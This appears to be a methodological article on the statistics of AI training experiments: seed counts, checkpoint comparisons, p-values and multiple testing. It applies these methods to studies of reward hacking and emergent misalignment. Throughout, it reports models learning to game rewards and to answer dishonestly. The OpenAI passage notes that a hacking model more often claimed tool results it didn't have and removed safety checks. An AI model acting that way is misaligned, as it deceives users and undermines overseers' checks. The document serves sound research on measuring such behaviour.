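Among the runs that hack, method A looks considerably worse. Over all runs, method B is worse, because it also causes hacking in runs that would otherwise have been careful. More runs wouldn't remove the contradiction, since the two averages measure different things. A permutation test on only the runs that hack would have the same problem, because the two groups are no longer comparable.

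Selecting which runs to report can also exclude a whole model. For training on documents without hints, Golechha and colleagues list misalignment scores only for the four runs that learned to hack, all of which used Olmo. The average of those scores therefore gives no information about the GPT-OSS runs that went through the same procedure.

Researchers can avoid much of this by reporting how many runs learned to hack, with an interval for the underlying probability. The plain bootstrap calculates this interval poorly. If all five runs hack, every resample contains five hacking runs, and the interval is 100% to 100%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* found that bootstrap intervals tend to miss the true rate too often when there are fewer than 50 observations and the rate is 80% or more. It recommends adding one artificial success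 and one artificial failure before resampling. The exact Clopper-Pearson interval for five out of five starts at 48%, so that result is compatible with a method that produces a hacking model only half the time.

### Runs that start hacking at different times

Runs that learn to hack may do so at different points in training. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs of two small Qwen models on coding tasks with loopholes. They define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks. Onset varied between runs with the same starting model, tasks and settings.

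They ran each of eight recipes ten times and used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five. The prediction was off by 23.5% on average. That error includes noise from both medians, so a single five-run median probably misses the recipe's true median by about 17%. The two sets of five runs also ranked the eight recipes somewhat differently, with a correlation of 0.67.

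Differences in onset can distort an average curve badly. Suppose that four runs each jump from a misalignment score of 0.25 to 0.45 as soon as they start hacking, at steps 6, 10, 14 and 18 of a 24-step training:

| Step | Runs that have jumped | Average score | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 of 4 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 2 of 4 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 3 of 4 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
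| 20 | 4 of 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

No run changed gradually, but the average rises smoothly, as if training were slowly making the model behave worse. The runs also seem to differ greatly at step 12, although they all end at exactly the same value.

Aligning the runs by onset, so that step 0 is when each run starts hacking, fixes this. All four curves then show the same sudden jump, and the standard deviation is zero throughout. This lets researchers measure how much the model changes separately from when it changes.

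Jose and Stastny argue that starting to hack earlier doesn't give a run more practice at hacking and so doesn't make it more misaligned. Once every answer in a GRPO group is a successful hack, the equal rewards no longer change the weights, so each run gets roughly the same amount of training in hacking, whenever it starts. In the document runs, misalignment did stay flat after hacking reached its ceiling, which supports comparing their final checkpoints. The argument wouldn't hold for a reward that keeps distinguishing between hacked answers.

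Aligning runs by onset can mislead in other ways. In the example, only three runs are left on the curve ten steps after onset, because the run with onset at step 18 ends six steps later. If runs with late onset end up less misaligned, average misalignment will rise when they drop out, even though no run has changed. The late run has also had three times as much ordinary training before onset as the run with onset at step 6, so any effect of that training is mixed into the curve. Control runs have no onset, so the fair comparison for each hacking run is a control checkpoint from the same training step.

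A training method can also affect when hacking starts. Deng and colleagues found that ordering the tasks from easy to hard made hacking worse, and that sampling more answers per prompt made it start sooner. A better order for the same tasks let them train 96.6% longer before hacking took over. If training stopped between the two onsets, one order would produce an honest model and the other a model that hacks, yet the curves could look identical when aligned by onset.

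Finally, some runs never start hacking. Deng and colleagues set the onset for these runs to the last training step. Suppose that three of five 200-step runs start hacking at steps 60, 80 and 100, and the other two never do. Dropping those two gives an average onset of 80, and setting them to 200 gives 128, but the true average depends on when they would have started, which is unknown. The median is 100 for any onset of 200 or later in those two runs.

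## Comparing checkpoints within one run

Researchers test a run at many checkpoints to find out when it starts reward hacking. Testing honesty at twenty checkpoints of one run takes far less compute than training twenty runs, but the checkpoints are not independent. Each one continues from the weights of the one before, so whatever the run picks up by chance early in training can carry over into all the later checkpoints.

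Suppose chance pushes one run's honesty score 5 points below the method's average in the first hundred steps, and it stays there. Twenty later checkpoints will all score low and agree closely, so their average will be a precise estimate of that run's score but still 5 points below the method's average. Testing more checkpoints from the same run therefore adds little information about the method.

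### Fluctuating weights and noisy tests

Neighbouring checkpoints can get different scores for two reasons, which *MaP* (Wang et al.) calls parameter instability and evaluation instability. Parameter instability comes from training. Each update depends on a small batch of data, so a checkpoint may be saved just after a few unhelpful updates. Evaluation instability is another name for evaluation noise.

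A team can separate sampling noise from fluctuation in the weights by re-testing one checkpoint. Suppose the scores of ten neighbouring checkpoints, from a stretch of training with no overall trend, have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and re-testing one of them ten times on the same prompts gives a standard deviation of 1.0 point. Variances add, so fluctuation in the weights has a standard deviation of √(1.8² − 1.0²), or about 1.5 points. Sampling more answers per prompt would reduce only the sampling noise.

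Wang and colleagues reduce the fluctuation by merging checkpoints, which means averaging the weights of the most recent N:

merged weights at step T = (θ_T + θ_(T−1) + … + θ_(T−N+1)) / N

We can model each checkpoint as an ideal set of weights plus random noise. If the noise in different checkpoints is independent, averaging the weights of N checkpoints divides the noise variance by N. Independence is a strong assumption because neighbouring checkpoints share nearly all their training, so the real reduction is probably smaller.

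One study tested merging during the pretraining of a model with 16.3 billion weights. For each protocol, it calculated Kendall's τ, which is the share of checkpoint pairs where the later one scores higher, minus the share where it scores lower. A score that always rises gives 1, and a random sequence gives about 0.

| Test | Single checkpoints, one answer | Last 5 merged | Solved if any of 16 answers is right | Both changes |
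|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.863 | 0.910 | 0.871 | 0.926 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 0.788 | 0.874 | 0.850 | 0.895 |
| HumanEval (code) | 0.378 | 0.310 | 0.374 | 0.631 |
| MBPP (code) | 0.579 | 0.839 | 0.794 | 0.778 |

Merging made the curves smoother on three of the four tests. For models trained on three different bodies of text, the scores of single checkpoints crossed so often that it was hard to tell which text was best for which skill. After merging, the models trained on mathematics, code and general knowledge each clearly led in their own area. Merging removes the fluctuation within each run, but it doesn't show how much a second run on the same text would differ.

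Kendall's τ is highest when scores keep rising, which is reasonable for mathematics during pretraining, but nobody knows in advance whether honesty should rise or fall. Merged checkpoints also overlap. If each merges the last four checkpoints, neighbours share three. A curve of merged scores therefore looks smooth even when nothing is changing, and treating its points as independent would exaggerate any trend.

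Merging also produces weights that never existed during training. If hacking starts suddenly during a run, averaging checkpoints from before and after the jump may produce a model that behaves like neither. A company that plans to release the last checkpoint needs that checkpoint's own score. Software usually stores an adapter as two matrices and adds their product to the original weights, so a team merging adapters has to average the products, because averaging the two matrices separately gives a different result.

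The average rate of honest answers is a better measure of honesty than whether at least one of several answers is honest. If a model answers a prompt honestly 90% of the time, at least one of four answers will be honest 99.99% of the time. If its honesty rate falls to 50%, that figure is still 93.75%, so a 40-point drop in honesty lowers the score by only about 6 points.

### Testing the same prompts at both checkpoints

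Suppose a team tests two checkpoints of one run on the same 500 prompts, and each checkpoint answers each prompt once. The earlier checkpoint answers 460 honestly and the later one 440.

| | Later answer honest | Later answer dishonest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier answer honest | 425 | 35 | 460 |
| Earlier answer dishonest | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 440 | 60 | 500 |

An unpaired test compares only the two scores, 92% and 88%, and does not use the middle of this table. The scores average 90%, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.90 × 0.10 × 2/500), or 0.019. The difference of 0.04 is 2.1 standard errors, so the p-value is about 0.035.

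The paired test, known as McNemar's test, uses only the 50 prompts whose label changed. An unchanged model can also flip 50 prompts, but it should flip about as many each way. The difference between the two counts would then have a standard deviation of √50, or 7.1. The observed difference is 35 − 15 = 20, so

z = 20/√50 = 2.8

The exact p-value, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 35 to 15 in 50 coin tosses, is 0.007. The paired test is stronger than the unpaired one because the 425 prompts that both checkpoints pass and the 25 that both fail add no noise to it. If the answers at the two checkpoints were unrelated, about 90 prompts would change instead of 50, and the paired z would drop to 2.1, the same as the unpaired z. With several answers per prompt, the team should again average the labels for each prompt first, then test the 500 differences.

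A p-value of 0.007 is good evidence that these two checkpoints differ in honesty on prompts like these, but it doesn't show that the training method lowers honesty. If the method had no average effect and the run-to-run standard deviation were 5 points, as in the earlier example, a change of 4 points or more in one run would be common.

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on its own answers to mathematics problems, keeping the answers that matched the majority of its attempts. They then counted the problems it lost for each one it gained. In the first run the ratio was 0.61, and resampling the problems gave an interval of 0.46 to 0.79. They repeated the training with two more seeds. On 175 problems that all three runs answered, the ratios were 0.55, 1.53 and 1.33, so the first run gained more problems than it lost and the other two lost more than they gained.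 Resampling problems within the first run did not reveal this variation between runs.

### Nineteen comparisons, one false alarm

A run with 20 checkpoints has 19 pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. If honesty never changes and the team tests every pair at the 5% level, it should expect 19 × 0.05 = 0.95 false alarms. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. Testing all 190 possible pairs would give 9.5 false alarms on average.

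Comparing each later checkpoint with the first one also gives 0.95 false alarms on average, but they come in clusters because all 19 comparisons use the same first score. If the starting model scored high by luck, many later checkpoints will look less honest.

The simplest way to correct for multiple tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 19 tests, a p-value has to be below 0.0026. The fall from 460 to 440, with p = 0.007, would count as significant if the team had planned only that comparison, but not if they picked it as the most striking of 19.

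The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the results called significant. The team sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/19, the second smallest with 2 × 0.05/19, and so on, then accepts every result up to the last one that passes. If the three smallest were 0.001, 0.004 and 0.007, their limits would be 0.0026, 0.0053 and 0.0079. All three pass, whereas Bonferroni accepts only the first. The final cutoff depends on how many real effects there are, so Xu and colleagues warn that the number of discoveries in two differently trained models may not be comparable. In their data the cutoffs were nearly equal, 0.0095 and 0.0094.

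A team can also avoid the problem by choosing one comparison in advance, such as the average of the last five checkpoints against the average of the first five. A slope fitted through all 20 scores would also work, but its usual p-value is unreliable. Standard regression assumes that each point deviates from the line independently, but each checkpoint inherits the deviations of the one before. If honesty scores follow a random walk with no tendency to rise or fall, standard regression over 20 checkpoints will find a significant slope in roughly 70% of runs. Such a slope correctly describes what happened in that run, but another run of the same method could easily slope the other way.

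### Measuring the noise on a model that hasn't changed

A team can measure how much scores vary by chance instead of calculating it. Xu and colleagues ran the same tests on a frozen copy of the starting model as on the trained models. Any change in the frozen copy's scores must be noise, and they call the size of that change the measured null.

Their frozen model seemed to change a good deal between two tests when it gave one temperature-0 answer to each of 200 problems. It solved 9 problems only on the first test and 6 only on the second. When they drew 128 answers per problem and counted a problem as solved only if the success rate was clearly above half, it lost one problem and gained none. On 1,163 problems of medium difficulty, this method reduced the share that changed from 18.9% to 0.8%.

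A simple binomial calculation predicted nearly the same noise as was measured for the method with 128 answers. It predicted no changes for the single temperature-0 answers, because it treats those answers as never varying. A team that scores honesty from one temperature-0 answer per prompt therefore has to measure the noise rather than calculate it.

One measurement of the noise is not enough. Xu and colleagues took hard competition problems that the model had failed 128 times out of 128 and counted how many it solved at least once in a later test. The frozen model "newly solved" 7 of 25, each with a single lucky answer, so requiring two correct answers brought the count to zero. But when they compared all 11 of their tests of the untrained model with one another, the stricter rule still gave false gains on 5.8% of such problems, and on 13.6% in the worst pair. Estimates of this false-gain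 rate from only four tests ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%, and it took nine tests before the estimate stayed within 2 points of the one from all 11.

Those 11 tests add no work, because every training run begins with a test of the same starting model. A team that trains five runs from one model should therefore test the starting model five times and keep all the scores. If it tests once and reuses the result, random error in that score will shift the measured change in all five runs in the same direction.

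A plot of honesty against training step can show the re-tests as a noise band. Suppose five re-tests of one checkpoint have a standard deviation of 1 point. If scores are normally distributed, a further test of the same weights will fall within 3.0 points of their average 95% of the time. The usual 2 points is too small because five tests estimate the spread only roughly. With eleven re-tests the band narrows to 2.3 points either side of the average, but covering all 19 later checkpoints at once takes about 4 points. Xu and colleagues found a similar effect in their counts. Their frozen model lost 5 of the 1,163 problems when tested twice, and a median of 8 when tested four times, the same number of tests as the trained models had.

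A score outside the band shows that the checkpoint behaves differently from the re-tested one, but the difference could still be ordinary fluctuation between neighbouring checkpoints. The band can also be too narrow later in training, because scores get noisier if the model becomes undecided on many prompts. Re-testing a late checkpoint as well as the first would reveal this.

Xu and colleagues also measured harm-avoidance by sending 50 mildly harmful requests to their stored checkpoints, four times each, and repeating the whole test three times. For one trained model the refusal rate changed by −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points. Only the second result was significant, and it remained so after they allowed for the four answers per request. A team that ran only that test could have reported that self-training erodes safety. The average of the three is −4.5 points, and Xu and colleagues conclude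 only that any change is smaller than about 11 points. Narrowing that range would take more requests.

Testing a frozen model can't reveal every fault in a test, because training may change how the test works. Xu and colleagues trained a model on a larger model's answers, and it learned to write answers as long as the larger model's. The share of its answers that hit the length limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3%, and it appeared to get more problems newly wrong than newly right. Accuracy among its finished answers rose from 65.6% to 84.5%, although those problems may have been easier. An honesty test could fail in the same way if the model mentions the heater recall in its last paragraph and the limit cuts that paragraph off. Teams should record the share of unfinished answers at every checkpoint.

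### Choosing a checkpoint after seeing the scores

Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally honest and the test has a standard deviation of 1 point. The lowest of the 20 scores will be about 1.9 points below the true score on average, so a paper that reports the worst checkpoint will show a drop that didn't happen. It is safer to choose checkpoints by another measure, as the UK AISI team did when it picked them by hand near the peak of hacking, but this can still favour one result if the two measures move together.

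In Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), the selection favours a reassuring result. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* argues that developers can usually prevent emergent misalignment by stopping training early. Schreiber and Goldstein used supervised fine-tuning to train 12 open models on insecure code, and on secure code for comparison, with two seeds per model. A judge scored the models' completions of 240 unfinished sentences for alignment, from 0 to 10. In 7 of the 23 combinations of model and seed that had alignment scores, the model trained on insecure code ended significantly less aligned than the one trained on secure code.

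For each of the seven, Schreiber and Goldstein worked backwards from the end of training to the latest checkpoint where the difference was not significant (p ≥ 0.05), and called that checkpoint safe. On average, these checkpoints had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task. For DeepSeek-V3.1, there is strong evidence that the change was not just noise. Its final scores were 3.06 and 4.42 points below those of the comparison models, and with the first seed the gap stayed near zero until step 8 of 40 and then grew quickly.

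The rule is weak because a non-significant difference may only mean that the test was too noisy, so noisier tests label more checkpoints as not misaligned. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base ended one run 1.34 points less aligned than its counterpart, but counted as not misaligned because p was 0.205. Qwen3-235B ended a run only 1.02 points less aligned, but counted as misaligned because p was below 0.001.

Searching through several checkpoints for a safe one raises the chance of accepting a misaligned one. Suppose eight checkpoints are all equally misaligned, and the test detects the misalignment 80% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one checkpoint looks safe is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. Correcting for multiple comparisons would increase that chance, since a stricter threshold makes differences harder to detect. When Schreiber and Goldstein applied such a correction to the final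 checkpoints, the number of cases found to be misaligned fell from seven to six. It would be safer to set the largest acceptable loss in advance, say half a point, and accept a checkpoint only if the confidence interval excludes a larger loss. The team should then retest the chosen checkpoint on prompts that weren't used to select it.

Schreiber and Goldstein also looked for safe checkpoints on TruthfulQA, a public test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The table covers every case where both seeds of a model got worse, and gives the last safe step with the share of the coding task learned by then:

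| Model | Test | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Alignment | Step 8 (93%) | Step 8 (100%) |
| Qwen3-235B | Alignment | Step 24 (97%) | Step 12 (75%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Truthfulness | Step 12 (99.7%) | Step 8 (100%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Truthfulness | Step 31 (100%) | Step 20 (100%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | Truthfulness | Step 20 (100%) | Step 3 (6%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Truthfulness | Step 12 (0%) | Step 32 (93%) |

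The safe step varies so much between seeds that a developer couldn't reuse it from one run in the next. For Qwen3-235B, step 24 was safe with one seed and 12 steps too late with the other. In the last two rows, early stopping preserved truthfulness with one seed and failed with the other. Schreiber and Goldstein describe the two failures as cases where a model learns untruthfulness together with the task. But with the other seed, the same models learned most or all of the task before learning untruthfulness, so the pattern may depend on the run rather than the model. Two runs per model are too few to tell.

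*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) used a different rule for reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the reasoning model o3-mini, and a version without safety training, with graders that rewarded incorrect answers about code, health, law or car maintenance. Misalignment increased during training, but later checkpoints also gave more incoherent answers. The team therefore picked the latest checkpoint with less than 5% incoherent answers, and less than 15% by a looser definition.

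This rule doesn't use the misalignment score, so it can't select checkpoints for being misaligned. But misalignment and incoherence rose together, so the latest checkpoint that passes is likely to be among the most misaligned of the coherent ones. A model that stays coherent for longer also gets more training before the cut-off, which may partly explain why the version without safety training became more misaligned. The supervised experiments in the same paper used three seeds per dataset, but the description of the reinforcement learning includes no repeated runs, so the difference between the two versions could also be partly chance.

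In a separate experiment on reward hacking, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared models at the same training step. One model in the o3-mini family, trained with a weak grader, learned to hack about 80% of the time. Another, trained on the same programming tasks with a strict grader, almost never tried to hack. Both scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but as training continued, the hacking model more often claimed results from tools it didn't have and removed safety checks, while both habits became rarer in the other model. This is direct evidence about honesty under reinforcement learning, and matching the steps removes the problem of unequal training, but the experiment compares only one run with each grader.

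Matching steps doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B by reinforcement learning with three seeds, on the same problems in the same order. All three runs collapsed into endless repetition, one after the first update, one after the second and one after the third. Comparing them after the first update would have shown one broken model and two working ones, even though all three ended up broken. A team can guard against this by publishing the whole curve for every run, including the controls, along with the score at a step chosen before training.

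## How many training runs a claim needs

A claim about a training method needs several runs, because twenty checkpoints from one run can't show how the next run will turn out. Researchers ran into this problem nearly a decade ago when they used deep reinforcement learning to train neural networks to play video games or control simulated robots.

### Advice from deep reinforcement learning

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson and colleagues (2017) ran one algorithm ten times with the same settings and different seeds. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the group averages looked like the results of different algorithms, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and the split with the largest gap between averages nearly always looks significant. The example therefore shows that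 five seeds can produce a misleading difference, but not how often this happens. They advised running many trials with different seeds and reporting every setting.

Colas and colleagues (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, note that every paper in one review used five seeds (separate training runs) or fewer. To find how many are enough, they used power analysis, which calculates how often a test raises a false alarm and how often it misses a real difference. The usual test, the t-test, divides the difference between two averages by its standard error, estimated from the spread of the runs. If two methods truly differ by one run-to-run standard deviation, a t-test on five runs of each detects the difference only about 29% of the time.

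In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) proposed ways to report results from only a few runs. One is the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores. Another is the stratified bootstrap, which estimates confidence intervals by resampling the runs separately for each game and recomputing the overall score. They warn that with three runs these intervals are too narrow.

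Later work took up some of this advice. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) uses the interquartile mean and stratified bootstrap intervals. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap by default, but notes that it needs more data than intervals based on the t distribution. Its worked example has 30 runs. With three to five runs, the t interval is safer if the scores are roughly normal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says that a single lucky seed is not evidence.

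A team using the stratified bootstrap on honesty tests should change it to resample whole runs, keeping all of a run's scores together. The stratified method resamples each test's runs separately, which makes sense in game-playing research because each game usually gets its own network. In post-training, each run produces one model that takes every test, and a run that happens to be dishonest will probably do badly on several tests at once. With three runs and six tests that rise and fall together, the stratified method would treat the 18 scores as independent and make the standard error too small by a factor of √6, about 2.4.

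### How large a difference can a few runs show?

Suppose a team trains a model n times with each of two reward functions and compares the average honesty scores. If σ is the run-to-run standard deviation, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n).

The table uses σ = 0.064, the value from Liu and colleagues' political-opinion scores for two of their three models after SFT and GRPO. The true σ for honesty scores could be higher or lower.

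| Runs per method | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval | True difference found 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.052 | ±0.145 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.040 | ±0.093 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.029 | ±0.060 | 0.085 |
| 20 | 0.020 | ±0.041 | 0.058 |

The interval shows roughly how large a measured difference has to be to count as significant. The values in the last column are larger because measured differences vary around the true difference. With three runs per method, if the true honesty scores were 0.90 under one reward and 0.77 under the other, the comparison would miss the difference about half the time.

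Small comparisons also exaggerate the effects they detect. If the true difference is 0.03, a comparison of five runs against five will usually reach significance only when chance makes the measured difference about three times as large.

To plan a study, a team can turn the calculation around and solve for n. The measured difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant, and it falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the true difference 20% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ, the true difference therefore has to be 2.80 standard errors, which gives:

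n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/Δ²

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning in post-training, applies this formula to the run-to-run standard deviation it measured, about 0.05. The right-hand column below shows the results for a standard deviation of 0.064.

| True difference | Runs per method if σ = 0.05 | Runs per method if σ = 0.064 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 16 | 26 |
| 0.03 | 44 | 72 |
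| 0.02 | 99 | 161 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. The formula treats σ as known, and estimating it from the runs requires about one more run per method.

Comparing a trained model with its starting model takes fewer runs, because the starting model's weights are fixed and only the trained model varies between runs. Detecting a change of 0.05 from the starting score takes about 15 runs in total, compared with 52 or more for a comparison of two methods. The team still needs to test the starting model enough times to measure its score precisely.

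The number of runs needed depends on σ, and with an estimate of 0.064 from three runs, the true value could be anywhere from 0.033 to 0.40. To detect a difference of 0.05, the team would need 7 runs per method at the low end and about 1,000 at the high end.

If a team has ten training conditions with three runs each, and the run-to-run variance is similar in all of them, it can average the ten variances to get a more precise estimate. An estimated standard deviation of 0.064 would then have an interval of about 0.049 to 0.092, which is good enough for planning.

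### The smallest p-value that a few runs can give

A permutation test avoids estimating σ, but with few runs there are few ways to group them, so its p-value can't fall below a certain limit. When both methods have the same number of runs, swapping the two groups gives an equally large difference in the other direction, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2 divided by the number of groupings:

| Runs per method | Possible groupings | Smallest two-sided p-value |
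|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

The UK AISI experiment had two seeds per setting, which is too few for any result to reach the 5% level on this test, however far apart the two groups' scores are. With four seeds per setting, a result can reach that level only if the groups' scores don't overlap.

The limit matters more when a team tests several traits. With seven traits, the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/7, or 0.0071, and a comparison of five runs against five can't reach it. Six runs against six have 924 groupings and a smallest p-value of 0.002, which is low enough to test up to 23 traits. A t-test can give smaller p-values from the same runs, but it assumes the scores are normally distributed, and five scores are too few to check that.

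When one condition takes less compute than the other, it can have more runs. In a permutation test, a single treatment run and n control runs can be grouped in n + 1 ways, so reaching p = 0.05 takes 19 controls, and the treatment run must have the most extreme score of all 20.

When each seed supplies a matched pair of results, a sign-flip test applies the same idea to the differences within pairs. If the two methods are equally good, each difference is as likely to be negative as positive. Eight seeds have 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns of signs, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/256, or about 0.008. With five seeds, the smallest is 2/32, or 0.0625.

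Salas (2026), in *Governance Records as Supervision*, used this test with eight training seeds. He trained Qwen3 14B by supervised fine-tuning on 24 of its own solutions to block-stacking puzzles, chosen either by a checking program or by the model itself. With the first seed, the model solved 102 of 160 puzzles after training on the checker's choices and 69 after training on its own. A paired test on the puzzles gave a p-value of about 2 in a million.

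Salas then repeated both versions with eight new seeds and tested each model three times. The checker did clearly better on two seeds, the model's own choices did clearly better on one, and five showed no clear difference. The sign-flip test gave p = 0.37. The average advantage was 3.2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of about 9.5 between seeds, compared with 20.6 points for the first seed. The tiny p-value was good evidence of a difference between those two trained models, but it couldn't show whether another pair would differ.

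Salas's third comparison, between the checker and a rule that accepted any solution in the correct format, is small enough to work through by hand. The eight differences, in solved puzzles summed over the three tests, were +88, −23, +159, −29, +116, +3, +39 and +96, which add up to 449. The two negative differences total 52, ignoring sign. Of the 256 ways to assign signs to these eight numbers, the ones that sum to at least 449 are those where the numbers made negative total 52 or less. Nine sets of numbers qualify: the empty set, 3, 23, 29, 39, 3 with 23, 3 with 29, 3 with 39, and 23 with 29. Their nine mirror images give sums of −449 or less, so p = 18/256, or 0.07. The checker probably helps a little here, but eight seeds weren't enough to establish it.

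Eight seeds were more than enough for Salas's main result, because the untrained model solved 1 of 80 puzzles in every test, while the trained models solved between 45 and 70. Salas studied planning, and honesty may vary more or less between seeds, but the same design would work for an honesty score.

### Behaviour that appears in only some runs

Averages are a poor summary when some runs learn a behaviour and others don't. Suppose two of ten runs learn to deceive users and score 0.60 for dishonesty, while the other eight score 0.02. The average is 0.136, which isn't close to any run's score, and its 95% t interval runs from −0.04 to 0.31, although a rate can't be negative. The interquartile mean drops both dishonest runs and gives 0.02. Agarwal and colleagues wanted a score that outliers couldn't distort, but in a safety test the outliers may be the most important result. As with reward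 hacking, a team should count the runs that showed the behaviour, using a cut-off fixed in advance.

If none of n runs shows the behaviour, it could still be common. Suppose each run has probability p of developing it. The chance that all n runs stay clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n):

| Clean runs, with no exceptions | The probability per run could still be as high as |
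|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

In Golechha and colleagues' experiment, GPT-OSS 120B did not learn to hack from documents alone in either of its two runs. That result is compatible with a method that produces hacking in up to 78% of runs.

The bounds assume that the test always detects the behaviour when a run has it. If it detects only 80% of such runs, the bound for five clean runs rises from 45% to 56%. Adding prompts can improve detection, but it can't bring the bound for five clean runs below 45%.

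A team can compare two methods with Fisher's exact test, which counts groupings of runs as the permutation test does. If four of five runs hack under one method and none of five hack under the other, p is 0.048. If only three hack under the first method, p is 0.17. Five runs per method can therefore show only a near-total difference in how often a behaviour appears.

### What recent studies do

Studies of honesty, safety and related traits vary in how many runs they use. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduced the EMERGE benchmark and fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets, with one seed for each of the 104 combinations. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested whether documents about a set of rules make a model follow those rules after later training, mostly with one seed per condition. *Alignment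 Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) used three seeds to study how quickly models lose and regain safe behaviour.

| Study | Training | Runs per condition | What the reported uncertainty covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domingues and colleagues | SFT | 1 | Test questions |
| Baines and colleagues | SFT, some GRPO | 1 in most cases | Mostly test answers |
| Golechha and colleagues | A variant of GRPO | 1 or 2 | Testing noise within each run |
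| Schreiber and Goldstein | SFT | 2 | A separate test for each seed |
| Huang and colleagues | SFT | 3 | Standard deviation between runs |
| Liu and colleagues | SFT, DPO, GRPO | 3 | Standard deviation between runs |
| Jose and Stastny | GRPO | 4 or 5 | Resampling and permutation of runs |
| Fraser and colleagues | SFT | 5 | Spread between runs |
| Salas | SFT | 8 | Exact test over seeds |
| Deng and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 10, for eight recipes | Error in predicting five runs from the other five |

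The bands in Huang and colleagues' plots show one standard deviation on either side of the average. With three runs behind each band, two bands that just touch correspond to p = 0.07, so a lack of overlap doesn't prove a difference, though readers often take it as proof.

A study with one run per condition can still show large differences. Domingues and colleagues rank models by their average score over thirteen datasets, so each model's score rests on thirteen training runs. Their intervals resample only the test questions, and they acknowledge that this leaves out variation between seeds. By those intervals, only Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 4B tie. If each run's score also had a standard deviation of 0.064 between seeds, the difference between two models would have a 95% interval of about ±0.05. The four models in the middle of the ranking, which score from 0.197 to 0.236, would then be indistinguishable.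 Ministral 3 14B, at 0.565, and Llama 3.3 70B, at 0.306, would still be distinguishable from the rest.

Their main finding is that two models with the same overall misalignment rate can misbehave in different ways. Among pairs with identical rates, the largest difference on any one behaviour was typically 0.28, four times the 0.07 expected from resampling the questions for one model. But if the run-to-run standard deviation is 0.064 on each behaviour, two runs of the same recipe would typically differ by about 0.17 on at least one of the eight behaviours. The finding probably still holds, but by a much smaller margin, since the 0.28 should be compared with 0.17 rather than 0.07.

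Domingues and colleagues also trained control models on harmless answers with the same seed. Training randomness could still explain differences from the controls, although they argue that it can't. Sharing a seed gives two runs the same starting adapter and may give them the same data order, but they learn from different answers, so their updates differ from the first step. The shared seed might make their random deviations similar and reduce the noise in the comparison, but only repeating the pair with other seeds would show whether it does.

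Baines and colleagues accidentally measured how much results vary between runs. Their models assign crews to trading voyages and can either follow a fictional charter or pick the cheapest crew. The control models read 5 to 190 million tokens of unrelated text instead of documents about the charter. After identical final training, the four Gemma 3 27B controls followed the charter in 40%, 32%, 26% and 43% of cases. These figures show no trend with the amount of unrelated text. If the amount doesn't matter, the four models are repeats of one recipe, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points. Each figure comes from 3,000 decisions, so testing noise accounts for only about one point of that. The standard deviation for the four Gemma 3 12B controls is 4.7 points.

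Given this spread, chance could easily explain the study's result with the smallest amount of charter text, where Gemma 3 27B followed the charter in 48% of cases, compared with 40% for the control. With the largest amount, the rates were 75% and 43%, a gap of nearly three standard errors. For a larger model, changing 2% of the final training examples cut charter-following from 90% to 13%, a drop far too large for the seed to explain.

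### The cost objection

Baines and colleagues say that more midtraining runs would have taken too much time and computing, and that testing a model on many more cases takes little of either compared with retraining it. Domingues and colleagues say that extra seeds for 104 combinations would also have taken too much time and computing.

One of Baines and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, on a Gemma 4 model with 31 billion parameters, took about three and a half days on eight H200 graphics processors (64 training steps of about 80 minutes each). The 52 runs needed to detect a difference of 0.05 at σ = 0.064 would take six months on the same machine.

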